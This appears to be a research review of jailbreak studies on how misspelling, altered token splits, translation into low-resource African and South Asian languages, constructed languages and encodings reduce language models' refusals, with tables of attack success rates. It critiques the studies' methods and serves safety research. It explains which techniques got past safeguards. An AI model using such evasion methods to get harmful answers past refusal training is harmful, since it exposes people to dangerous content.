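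Randomly scrambling letters flipped the gap for 88% of requests on the same model, so the positions of the changes need not be chosen deliberately. But in a separate test of seven kinds of alteration on 200 requests, including added spaces and scrambled letters, each kind produced fully harmful answers to only one to six requests. Ordinary typing errors appear to matter even less. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that such errors usually leave the substance of a model's reply unchanged, although errors in about half the words of one harmful request got it past Llama 3.1 8B's safety training.

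### Phonetic misspelling in mixed Hindi and English

People who mix Hindi and English online often spell words by sound, as an English speaker might write "skool" for "school". Researchers tested how this affects refusal using 460 harmful requests in three forms: English, a Hindi-English mix in Latin letters, and the same mix with sensitive words misspelt by sound. All three forms presented the request as a hypothetical scenario, so comparing them can show the effect of changing the language and spelling, but not the effect of the scenario.

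The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) for each form and the share of answers to the misspelt requests that were relevant to the request.

| Model | ASR in English (%) | ASR in mixed text (%) | ASR in misspelt mixed text (%) | Relevant answers to misspelt text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9 | 34.3 | 62.8 | 94.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4 | 24.8 | 49.7 | 98.8 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24.5 | 65.0 | 54.7 | 65.0 |
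| Mistral 7B | 67.6 | 74.1 | 68.0 | 74.5 |

Both mixed versions contain Hindi, so the difference between them is the best estimate of the effect of misspelling. Misspelling raised success by about 28 percentage points on Llama and 25 on GPT-4o mini, the two strictest models in English. It lowered success by 10 points on Gemma and 6 on Mistral. The relevance of their answers also fell, from 89% to 65% for Gemma and from 94% to 75% for Mistral, which suggests that these models understood the misspelt requests less well. GPT-4o mini also graded the answers, including its own.

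The researchers conclude that tokenisation is the root cause. They calculated how much each token contributed to a refusal by Llama 3 8B. In English, words such as "hate" contributed strongly, even in the middle layers. After misspelling, the tokeniser split the words into harmless-looking pieces that contributed little. This illustrates the theory, but the researchers chose requests on which misspelling had already worked. Misspelling also changes the letters, and the published example uses Hindi words in place of several English ones, including "discrimination" and "purpose". The analysis therefore cannot separate the effect of the tokens from the effect of the wording.

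A second analysis supports Li and colleagues' view that the late layers are important. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell harmful English requests from harmless ones using Llama's internal states, then applied them to the misspelt versions. The classifiers were right about 99% of the time in layers 7 to 17 of 32, but no better than chance from layer 24 on. The middle layers apparently represent harmfulness similarly in both forms, while the later layers do not. That difference may be a symptom of the failure to refuse rather than its cause, because when the researchers retrained the later layers to make the two representations alike, the classifiers worked again but attack success fell only from 46% to 40%.

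The researchers also tested image generators, including Nano Banana Pro, which Google built on Gemini 3 Pro. Averaged over five categories of harmful image, requests to this model succeeded 43% of the time in English, 51% in mixed text and 67% in misspelt mixed text. The rise is substantial, although the model was already permissive in English. For the older Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the rate fell from 32% in English to 21% in mixed text and 26% in misspelt mixed text, partly because a separate content filter blocked more of the requests. These results may not hold for text conversations with Gemini 3 Pro.

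### The same text with different tokens

Geh and colleagues' experiment gives the most direct evidence about tokens. Llama 3's tokeniser normally splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but "peng" and "uin" spell the same word. They re-split harmful requests this way without changing any characters, and searched for splits that made the models more likely to comply. They used three small open models, Llama 3 (1 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion).

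They then sampled 32 replies to each request with its canonical tokenisation and 32 with the altered one. They averaged the scores of all the replies, so the altered version did not benefit from counting only its best attempt. Their main measure was StrongREJECT, an automated grader that scores each reply from 0 to 1. Refusals score low, as do useless or off-topic answers. They also had GPT-4o mini rate each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and counted only a 5 as a success. The table shows the results for AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests.

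| Model | StrongREJECT, canonical | StrongREJECT, altered | Rated 5 of 5, canonical (%) | Rated 5 of 5, altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | .023 | .275 | 1.06 | 23.65 |
| Gemma 2 | .020 | .150 | 0.55 | 6.14 |
| OLMo 2 | .015 | .214 | 0.29 | 10.79 |

A StrongREJECT score is an average level of harmful compliance, so a score of .275 does not mean that 27.5% of the requests succeeded. The stricter count better indicates how often the models produced a seriously harmful answer.

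Both measures rose on all three models, and also on two smaller sets of 100 and 45 requests. The size of the increase varied widely. On the set of 100, the share of replies with the top harm rating rose from 5.12% to 39.41% for Llama 3 but only from 0.09% to 1.44% for Gemma 2.

The canonical tokenisation is an exact plain-English baseline here because the model, the text and the number of replies are the same, so the change in the scores must come from the tokens. In Tang and colleagues' experiment with glitch tokens, a different split of the same text made answers safer. Together, the two experiments establish that tokenisation can affect refusal independently of spelling or wording.

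It is unknown how much of Li and colleagues' result this explains. Their added spaces changed the spelling as well as the tokens, and they did not test a version that changed only the tokens. Geh and colleagues used non-canonical splits throughout the request, so they did not test whether breaking up the harmful words in particular is what matters.

A search selected these splits as well, and there is little evidence on random ones. Geh and colleagues tried random splits on a single harmful request, with 16 splits at each distance from the canonical tokenisation and 32 replies to each split. The canonical version tended to score lowest. As the distance increased, Llama 3's score rose and then fell, perhaps because the model began to misunderstand the request, while OLMo 2's score tended to keep rising.

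### Why the meaning survives

Geh and colleagues used 15 harmless multiple-choice questions, such as one asking for the capital of France, to check whether models still understand text with altered splits. They sampled 128 splits of each question at each distance from the canonical split. Accuracy declined gradually as the splits became more unusual. This is a very small test, but its results agree with those of Zheng and colleagues on 20 benchmarks. Both studies used English, and *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* reports that models handle unusual splits better in some languages than in others.

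Models seem to learn during training to represent different splits of the same text similarly. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) gave OLMo 2 7B the same programming problems with different splits and compared its internal states at several stages of pre-training. As training went on, the differences shrank in every tracked layer except the last, where they grew. Jain and colleagues also cite evidence that early layers reassemble the pieces of a word into something close to its usual form.

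The remaining differences can still change the output. Jain and colleagues found that OLMo 2 solved some programming problems only when the researchers re-split the text, and that re-splitting could hurt its performance on easy problems. A model can therefore understand a text in two different splits and still respond to them differently. The growth in the last layer is weak evidence for why refusals fail late, because that layer differs from the one before it only by a rescaling step, and the problems were harmless.

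Geh and colleagues suggest that refusal carries over less well than meaning because safety training uses much less data than pre-training. They argue that pre-training uses enough data for a model to learn a word's meaning across many of its possible splits, while safety training affects mainly the canonical split. They did not test this explanation by varying the amount of safety training.

Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that the amount of training data does not fully explain why helpful answers carry over to unusually split words better than refusals do. They found that models learn to answer unusually split questions fluently during supervised fine-tuning, which, like refusal training, uses far less data than pre-training. This depended on a format that separates the user's message from the reply, so that the model does not continue the message in what looks like the same broken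 spelling. A small amount of training on ordinary splits can evidently produce behaviour that carries over to unusual ones, and why refusals carry over less well remains unexplained.

### Why a text-only interface blocks altered splits

Users cannot send altered splits to a model through a chat window, or through a program that sends text to the company's interface, because the company's own tokeniser splits the text. A service that accepts lists of tokens can remove altered splits by converting the tokens back into text and splitting it again.

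Geh and colleagues' search also relied on the probabilities that a model assigns to possible replies, which many commercial providers keep private. Neither obstacle exists for an open model, because whoever runs it can feed in any sequence of tokens and read the probabilities.

Added spaces and misspellings are part of the text, so they reach the model through any chat window unless the service corrects them first.

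## Translating requests into rare natural languages

Anyone can translate a request with a free translation service and enter it in an ordinary chat window. Researchers have tested translation far more often than constructed languages, so it provides most of the evidence on how reliably models refuse requests in unfamiliar languages. The first tests, in 2023, found large drops in refusal. Some newer commercial models refuse almost as reliably in rare languages as in English, while others still answer many requests that they would refuse in English.

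### The first tests, in 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench into 12 languages. They sent each version to GPT-4, translated the replies back into English and labelled them by hand. The table shows the results for English and the four low-resource languages, meaning those with little text available for training.

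| Language | Answered (%) | Refused (%) | Unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 99.04 | 0.00 |
| Zulu | 53.08 | 17.12 | 29.80 |
| Scottish Gaelic | 43.08 | 45.19 | 11.73 |
| Hmong | 28.85 | 4.62 | 66.53 |
| Guarani | 15.96 | 18.27 | 65.77 |

The best-known figure from this study is 79%, which is higher than the rate for any single language. It counts a request as a success if GPT-4 answered it in at least one of the four languages, so each request had four chances. If success in one language were independent of success in the others, the combined rate would be

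1 − (1 − 0.531)(1 − 0.431)(1 − 0.289)(1 − 0.160) = 0.84

The actual figure is slightly lower because translations into the different languages tended to succeed on the same requests. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, an August 2026 review, still gives 79% as the success rate for translation into low-resource languages, but the average for a single language was 35%.

The effect is large by either measure. Four independent tries at the English rate would produce at least one success only about 4% of the time, compared with 79% for the four languages. Success rates were much lower in widely used languages, at 0.6% in Italian, 2.7% in Mandarin and 6.5% in Hindi.

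The low success rates in Hmong and Guarani mostly reflect unclear replies rather than refusals. About two thirds of GPT-4's replies to requests in each language were unclear, and in many of these it named the language or translated the request into English. It refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong requests.

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a smaller effect in the same direction. Its test set, MultiJail, consists of 315 harmful requests that native speakers translated into nine languages. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 0.95% of the requests in English and to an average of 10.16% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, the three low-resource languages. For ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate rose from 0.63% to 14.92%. Both studies used the same version of GPT-4, so the gap between 10% and 35% must come from the choice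 of languages and requests, the translations or the grading.

Deng and colleagues classed a language as low-resource if it made up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. A language's class only roughly predicted how safe the answers were. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 18.1% of requests in Thai, a medium-resource language, but to 7.9% in Swahili, a low-resource one.

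They also tried adding an English role-play instruction designed to get around safety training. ChatGPT then gave unsafe answers to 72% of the English requests and 81% of the translated ones, so the instruction had a far larger effect than the translation. When they translated the instruction too, the rate for translated requests fell from 81% to 59%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages, probably because ChatGPT understood the instruction less well in those languages.

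### Seven commercial models and four African languages

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (May 2026), Marx and Dunaiski tested whether translation still worked as a jailbreak on seven models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 mini. They used Google Translate to put requests into Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu (the Zulu of the GPT-4 study). They then translated the results back into English to check them and kept only those whose meaning had survived best. This left 47 single requests from MultiJail and 55 longer conversations. They labelled the replies by hand.

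Translating a single request had little effect. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies to more than 10% of the requests in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu (about eight requests) and 13.0% in Swahili (about six). English had the lowest rate of harmful replies on every model, but across all the models together the rates did not differ significantly between languages (p = 0.089). A test with 47 requests could easily miss a small effect. Language did significantly change the mix of harmful, harmless and irrelevant replies.

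Marx and Dunaiski conclude that safeguards have improved since 2023, citing a test that year in which ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 83.49% of the MultiJail requests in Swahili. That figure comes from Deng and colleagues' test with the added role-play instruction. Without it, the rate was 7.94%, which is close to the new results, so the comparison provides little evidence of improvement.

The longer conversations spread a harmful aim over several messages, which a program sent in a fixed order regardless of the model's replies. In English, between 52.7% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 83.6% (GPT-4o mini) of these conversations produced harmful replies. High English rates were likely because the conversations came from a collection that had already succeeded against a language model. They left little room for translation to raise the rates further.

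Marx and Dunaiski then asked native speakers to correct the opening message and continue the conversation themselves. They ran this test only on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok. The table shows, for each version, the average share of conversations that produced harmful replies.

| Language | Fixed script, seven models (%) | Led by a person, three models (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
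| English | 72.73 | 88.05 | +15.32 |
| Afrikaans | 69.35 | 89.39 | +20.04 |
| Swahili | 62.34 | 63.33 | +0.99 |
| isiZulu | 49.09 | 61.74 | +12.65 |
| isiXhosa | 45.71 | 58.02 | +12.31 |

With the fixed script, all four languages had lower average scores than English, with isiZulu 24 points lower and isiXhosa 27. The gains from human involvement are the same in the abstract and the table, but the conclusion lists them as 30.6% for isiZulu and 28.6% for isiXhosa, with no explanation for the difference. The overall rate for conversations led by a person also differs, from 75.8% in the abstract to 77.1% in the conclusion.

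### Poor translation or stronger refusal

Marx and Dunaiski argue that isiXhosa and isiZulu scored low because of poor Google translations, not because the models refused more firmly in those languages. They found more irrelevant and nonsensical replies in both, which is good evidence that the models misunderstood the messages. But a model with poor isiXhosa could misunderstand even a perfect translation.

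They also report correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between translation quality and success. They do not say how many data points they used, and if they compared language averages, they had at most five. The correlation could also reflect how much of each language the models saw in training. Afrikaans and Swahili each make up 0.0095% of Common Crawl, isiZulu 0.0011% and isiXhosa 0.0007%, so the two languages with the worst translations are also the two that models have probably seen least.

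The conversations led by people cannot isolate the effect of correcting the language, because the speakers also read each reply and adapted their next message to it, for up to ten messages. In English, where nothing needed translating, the success rate still rose by 15 points, more than in isiXhosa or isiZulu. Adapting to the replies could therefore account for the whole gain in those two languages, as could the change from seven models to three.

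Success rates also varied widely between speakers, from 29% to 79% in isiZulu and from 37% to 74% in isiXhosa, so at least one speaker of each language did worse than the automatic script. Swahili had only one speaker. A fairer test would have sent the corrected translations in the same fixed order as the originals. This experiment is not enough to establish the abstract's claim that translation quality is the critical factor in these languages.

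Deng and colleagues sent ChatGPT human and machine translations of the same requests. An average of 10.19% of answers were unsafe with human translation and 11.15% with machine translation. Human translation made little difference in this test, though the languages included Chinese, Italian and others that translation software handles well.

Worse translation can appear to raise the success rate. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated requests from English into another language, back into English, and into the other language again. This raised the success rate from 14% with a single translation to 51% for Korean on Aya Expanse 8B, and from 15% to 48% for Hindi on Llama 3.1 8B. They counted any reply that was not a refusal as a success, so a harmless reply to a garbled request would raise their rate. Such a reply would lower the rate reported by Marx and Dunaiski, who counted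 only harmful replies.

### A comparison of ten languages

In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested six models in ten languages, using 200 requests from the HarmBench test set. GPT-4o graded the answers. The table shows the share of unsafe answers in English and in the three low-resource languages.

| Model | English (%) | Bengali (%) | Swahili (%) | Telugu (%) |
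|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.0 | 15.5 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.5 | 44.5 | 17.0 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 | 38.0 | 33.0 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |

The four open models gave many more unsafe answers in the rare languages, while the two commercial models barely changed. For Claude Sonnet 4, English and Swahili tied as the least safe of the ten languages, but it gave only 12 unsafe answers out of 200 in English and 3 in Bengali. Claude gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of the AdvBench requests in English and 1.5% in Swahili. It seems to have refused nearly everything in every language, so the order of the languages means little.

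The pattern changed when Atil and colleagues rewrote the requests as formal logic. On Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe answers rose from 6% to 74% in English but fell from 50% to 40% in Telugu. The fall in Telugu resembles the drop that Deng and colleagues saw when they translated the role-play instruction. Both tricks depend on the model following complicated text, which it does best in languages it knows well.

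### TukaBench and newer models

The most recent large test, *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), compared English with seven African languages on 16 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-4.1 graded each reply as a harmful answer, a refusal or a deflection. A deflection neither refuses nor does what was asked, usually because the model seems not to have understood.

Averaged over all the models, harmful answers rose only from 15.8% in English to 17.2% in six of the African languages. Refusals fell much further, from 78.1% to 62.7%, because deflections more than tripled, from 6.1% to 20.1%. The small rise in harmful answers is therefore not evidence that the models' refusal behavior transferred well to these languages.

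These averages also hide differences between the sets of requests. Most requests were new, about African settings, and first written in English. Akinode and colleagues discarded any that GPT-5.2 readily refused, which probably raised the English baseline. A separate set of 100 requests, which people translated without changing the content, better measures the effect of language. The table shows averages over all seven languages, calculated from the published results.

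| Model | Harmful, English (%) | Harmful, African languages (%) | Deflected, English (%) | Deflected, African languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 2.9 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 4.4 | 4 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 7.6 | 3 | 18.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 10 | 8.0 | 4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 15.0 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7 | 18.3 | 1 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0 | 19.3 | 0 | 11.6 |
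| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 32.1 | 0 | 16.9 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 is very strict in English but gave harmful answers to 11% of requests in Swahili, 47% in Chichewa and 58% in Yoruba. The Chichewa and Yoruba rates are close to GPT-4's rate in Zulu in 2023, so the problem persists. Claude Opus 4.8, from the same company, and GPT-5.2 changed little between languages. A low rate of harmful answers in English therefore does not predict how a model behaves in other languages. Some developers already include many languages in safety training, which may account for part of the variation.

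The grading makes these figures less precise. Native speakers checked 1,500 replies from five of the models, and GPT-4.1 agreed with their majority verdict 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. On a sample of 50 requests, the speakers judged 26% of GPT-5.2's replies harmful. Those requests may have been harder than the translated set, but GPT-5.2 could also be less safe in these languages than the table suggests.

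### Fragmented tokens or scarce training data

Rare languages usually have both fragmented tokens and little training text, and none of these translation experiments shows which of the two weakens refusal. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) hypothesises that fragmentation stops safety training from carrying over to other languages. Akinode and colleagues likewise suggest, without testing this, that inefficient tokenisation explains why models deflect so many requests in Amharic, the only language in their study with a non-Latin script.

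Models' internal states often distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in rare languages, even when the models fail to refuse. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Aziz, Hanif and Koto also built a harmfulness score from the models' internal states in high-resource languages. In most of the other languages, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time.

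Harmful requests in low-resource languages produced a weaker internal signal overall, often too weak to trigger a refusal. When Aziz and colleagues strengthened that signal in Qwen 2.5 7B, many of the missing refusals returned. Much of the failure therefore occurs between recognising harm and refusing. The experiment doesn't show why the signal is weaker, since fragmented tokens and scarce training data could each weaken it.

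Writing the same language in a different script may separate the effect of token fragmentation from the effect of the language itself, because it changes the tokens but keeps the words. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compares South Asian languages in their own scripts and in Latin letters. With Qwen 2.5's tokeniser, the Latin version needs 28 to 75% as many tokens as the version in the language's own script. With GPT-4o's, the two versions need about the same number for most of the languages. If fragmentation weakens refusal, writing requests in Latin letters should strengthen refusal on models with tokenisers like Qwen's.

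Experiments on switching to Latin letters have given opposite results. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicJR*, tested 12 models on South Asian languages and found that the switch cut the attack success rate from 75.5% to 41.6%. Ifebi and colleagues found that it raised the rate for Hindi on Llama 3.1 8B from 15% to 99%.

Neither result isolates the effect of tokenisation. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's attacks used harmless tasks, and measures related to tokenisation correlated with success at only about 0.3, which would explain roughly a tenth of the variation. Ifebi and colleagues counted every reply that was not a refusal, including confused ones. Changing the script also changes how familiar the text is to a model, which may have been trained on much more Hindi in its own script than in Latin letters.

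*IndicSafe* (2026) rules out script coverage as the cause of safety differences among 12 South Asian languages, because two tokenisers could encode all the test requests without unknown tokens. Neither tokeniser belongs to a model in the safety test, and text without unknown tokens can still be fragmented.

Statistics can partly separate the effects of token fragmentation from those of scarce training data. *The Token Tax* (2025) reports that accuracy on test questions tends to fall as tokens per word rise, but cautions that the trend probably also reflects scarce training data. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) analyzes both factors together across 30 languages. After controlling for tokens per character, a language's share of web text still predicted how strongly a model represented its usual assistant persona, so fragmentation alone does not explain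 the differences in this internal measure. The analysis did not cover refusals.

Atil and colleagues' results also suggest that the tokeniser is not the only factor. Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B use the same tokeniser, so they received the same tokens for each request. The 7B model gave unsafe answers more often in Bengali (44.5%) than in Swahili (17.0%), while the 14B model gave them more often in Swahili (39.5%) than in Bengali (15.5%). Something other than tokenisation must have caused this reversal, perhaps how well each model understood Swahili.

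A direct test would be to train two models on the same text with different tokenisers, give them the same safety training and compare their refusals in each language.

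## Constructed languages and invented codes

A refusal rate in a newly invented language means little until researchers know how much the model understood. Such a language seems ideal for testing refusal because neither pre-training nor safety training can have covered it, but for the same reason the model may not understand it.

### What models know of existing constructed languages

Some constructed languages borrow their words from natural ones. The sentence "All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights" starts "Tote le esseres human nasce libere" in Interlingua, and anyone who knows English and some Italian can guess most of it. In Kotava, whose vocabulary is entirely invented, the same sentence starts "Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf".

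*ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this difference affects language models. Ten open models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash translated sentences between English and 21 constructed languages. Sixteen of the languages have borrowed vocabulary, and five (Klingon, Quenya, Sindarin, Kotava and Láadan) have invented vocabulary. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely a translation's characters and words match those of a reference translation.

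When translating into English, the open models averaged 35.2 for borrowed vocabularies and 14.5 for invented ones. A model can get part of each score without understanding the text, because any two texts in Latin letters overlap somewhat. Copying the original sentence would have scored about 15 for borrowed vocabularies and 10 for invented ones. The table shows how far the models' average scores were above or below the score for copying.

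| Models | Direction | Borrowed vocabulary | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open models | Into English | +20.1 | +4.5 |
| Ten open models | From English | +5.9 | −1.8 |
| Two commercial models | Into English | +33.8 | +31.1 |
| Two commercial models | From English | +22.6 | +15.6 |

The open models understood little of the languages with invented words, and their translations into those languages scored lower than the untranslated English sentences. The commercial models understood both kinds of language about equally well. When asked to translate "A woman is reading" into Klingon, both commercial models gave the correct "laDtaH be'", while one open model repeated a single word.

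The commercial models probably learned Klingon from its published dictionary and the writing of its active online community, much as they learned Welsh or Zulu. All 21 languages are well enough established to have an international language code, so this does not mean that GPT-5.5 could read a newly invented language.

Two further experiments suggest that the open models mainly lacked vocabulary. When Jeong and colleagues added dictionary entries to the prompt, Qwen3.5 9B's score rose by an average of 9.8 points for invented vocabularies and 5.1 for borrowed ones. They also trained the model on translated sentences. After about a million tokens per language, its score for translating Klingon into English rose from 9.7 to 55.4, while its score for Esperanto rose only from 60.5 to 63.0. Progress on Klingon and Quenya was slow for about the first 16,000 tokens, then became rapid.

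Ambiguity is also an obstacle. Toki Pona has only about 130 words, so its speakers describe a hovercraft as a "water-moving house". The two commercial models averaged 52.1 when writing Toki Pona but 34.5 when translating it into English, because translating from it requires working out which of many possible meanings the writer intended. A request translated into such a small language can lose the details that made it harmful.

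For a test of refusal, Esperanto is therefore more like a natural language than a newly generated one. Even a fairly small open model understands it well and has seen enough of it in training that its refusals might carry over. Jeong and colleagues did not test refusal, so their results show only whether a model is likely to understand a request.

### Languages made for a single test

In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) tested how well a model can read a language it has never seen. They created languages that could not have appeared in training by encrypting French and Latin texts, using a method that hid the words but kept the grammar regular and a different key for each of 1,400 test items. They then asked GPT-4o mini to translate the items, none of which was longer than a sentence.

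The prompt always included dictionary entries for the main words. Some versions added example translations from a grammar book, and others added full excerpts from the book, including its explanations. The table shows how often the model's English translation was exactly right when it answered immediately and when it reasoned first.

| Help in the prompt | Immediate answer (%) | Reasoning first (%) |
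|---|---|---|
| Dictionary entries | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Dictionary entries and examples | 14.4 | 22.8 |
| Dictionary entries and grammar excerpts | 31.2 | 32.4 |

A translation with one wrong word normally scored zero, so the model that scored 2% in the first row may still have understood some of the text. For example, it could have recognised the word for "horse" but missed the plural. That might be enough for a model to guess the topic of a request, though probably not to answer it in detail.

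The averages also combine very different tasks. With grammar excerpts, the model correctly translated nearly all simple plurals such as "the corals", but only 26% of phrases like "the crosses that we chose" when it answered immediately and 4% when it reasoned first. Translating from English into the invented languages was harder, with accuracy of zero when the model had only dictionary entries and at most 9.5% when it had grammar excerpts.

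Fine-tuning on many encrypted forms of French roughly doubled the accuracy of translation into English when the prompt included grammar excerpts, to between 61 and 64%. On encrypted Latin, average accuracy across the different prompts fell from about 10% to 1%. The model got better at languages built like French but did not gain a general ability to read new ones. Taguchi and Sproat (2026), in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, also found that models handle common grammatical patterns better than rare ones in newly made languages.

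GPT-4o mini is an old and fairly weak model, but Marmonier and colleagues report that GPT-4o, o1-preview and Gemini 1.5 Pro could not decipher the languages either. They warn that later models might. Models of that period, at least, would have found a harmful request written entirely in a new language close to unreadable without a dictionary or grammar, so the absence of a harmful answer would not have been evidence about their safety training.

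### Encoded requests in SORRY-Bench

A code such as Morse is easier to read than a new language, because each symbol stands for a letter of an ordinary English word. Even so, most models could not read encoded requests in 2024. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) gave eight models 440 unsafe instructions, each in plain English and in four standard encodings. They measured how often a reply provided substantial help, and counted all other replies, including nonsense, as refusals.

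The table shows this fulfilment rate for plain English, then the highest and lowest rates among the four encodings. The encoded rates are the plain-English rates plus the published changes.

| Model | Plain English (%) | Highest encoded rate (%) | Lowest encoded rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 46 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | 3 | 0 |
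| Gemma 7B | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35 | 5 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 67 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68 | 1 | 0 |

Every model except GPT-4o gave fewer helpful replies in all four encodings than in plain English, with drops of about 15 to 68 percentage points. The size of the drop depended mostly on how permissive the model was in plain English. OpenChat dropped by 68 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo by 16 at most, but both ended near zero. Xie and colleagues say the drops occurred because the models could not understand or carry out the encoded instructions and often replied with nonsense.

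GPT-4o's fulfilment rate rose by 12 and 16 points in two of the encodings and fell by 20 and 30 points in the other two, most likely because it could read the first two well and the others badly. Wei and colleagues had found the same pattern a year earlier, when GPT-4 answered requests in Base64 that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2025) also found that more capable models can be more vulnerable to requests in made-up codes. A low fulfilment rate on an old or small model therefore does not reliably predict the rate on newer ones.

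### The Failure-First test of a generated language

Failure-First, a research project on how AI systems fail under attack, tested refusal in Tikauian, a language generated by a program. Tikauian has its own sounds, grammar and word endings, and a vocabulary of about 1,250 words. Its word order is object, verb, subject, which very few natural languages use.

In *Failure-First Evaluation of Embodied AI Safety*, Wedd (2026) took 17 prompts from a collection of older attempts to get around safety training and wrote each in five variants, for a total of 85 scenarios. These were sent to five models through a free service, but four of the models returned only empty responses. Wedd attributes this to the service's limits, since no input tokens were recorded for those models either. All the usable results therefore come from one model, Llama 3.3 70B.

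Another model graded 80 of Llama's replies and classed 42 as full compliance, 11 as partial compliance and 26 as refusals. Counting only full compliance gives a strict attack success rate (ASR) of 52.5%. A keyword rule had put the ASR at 92.7%, largely because it counted attempts to translate the text as compliance. Even 52.5% may be too high, since Failure-First treats its grading model's scores as upper bounds.

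The same requests in plain English had a strict ASR of 53.3% (8 of 15), so the test found no encoding effect. However, the model was so permissive in English that an effect would have been hard to detect.

Wedd gives 95% intervals of 41.7 to 63.1% for the generated language and 30.1 to 75.2% for English. The first is probably too narrow because its calculation treats the 80 replies as independent. They came from only 17 source prompts, and a prompt that worked in one variant may have been more likely to work in the others.

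The results varied considerably between variants. The intervals below assume 16 graded replies per variant, which fits the published percentages, although Failure-First gives the sample sizes only as a range of 12 to 20.

| Variant | Full compliance (%) | 95% interval (%) | Full or partial compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several changes combined | 75.0 | 51–90 | 81.2 |
| "GLT" | 56.2 | 33–77 | 62.5 |
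| Sound patterns | 56.2 | 33–77 | 62.5 |
| Token boundaries | 56.2 | 33–77 | 75.0 |
| Misleading sentence structure | 18.8 | 7–43 | 50.0 |

The gap between the combined variant (12 of 16) and the one with misleading sentences (3 of 16) is larger than chance would usually produce. The reason is unclear, but misleading sentences may have made the requests harder to understand, which would also fit the high share of partial answers. The three variants in the middle had identical rates of full compliance, so they provide no evidence that changing the token boundaries mattered more than changing the sounds.

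The meaning of "GLT" is also uncertain. The project's first post describes it as glitch patterns and unusual characters, while Wedd describes it as a change of grammar only. These changes are very different, so the GLT result cannot support a conclusion about either.

### Words that stayed in English

Tikauian's 1,250 words did not cover everything in the source prompts, so the program left missing words in English, inside square brackets. Failure-First gives "chatgpt", "pretend" and "developer" as examples, and describes the result as a hybrid encoding. A harmless request encoded this way might use Tikauian words for "how", "make" and "with" but still contain "[saxophone]" and "[varnish]", so a model could guess its subject without knowing any Tikauian.

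This partial disguise makes the 52.5% hard to interpret. Being able to read the English words may have led Llama to answer some requests and refuse others. According to Li and colleagues' theory, splitting the words that carry the harmful meaning weakens refusal. A small general vocabulary is likely to lack those words, and if they stayed in English, the tokens most closely linked to refusal stayed intact.

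The project's token counts don't show how much the encoded text fragmented, because its two posts describe the main figure in incompatible ways. In the first, the encoded prompts took about half as many tokens as the English originals (a ratio of 0.48). In the second, Failure-First gives a compression ratio of 0.5 for the encoded text and about 3 for natural English. Plain English would score 1 if the ratio compared a text's token count with that of its English original, so the second description makes sense only as a measure of how much text each token covers. That implies heavy fragmentation rather than fewer tokens.

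Both posts also give a figure of 2.5 for fragmentation. If that means 2.5 times as many tokens per word, a prompt with about half the original's tokens would have only about a fifth of its words (0.48 ÷ 2.5 = 0.19), and the translation would have lost much of the request. The posts describe 52.2% of the tokens as out of vocabulary but do not define the term. The test therefore provides no reliable evidence about the role of tokenisation.

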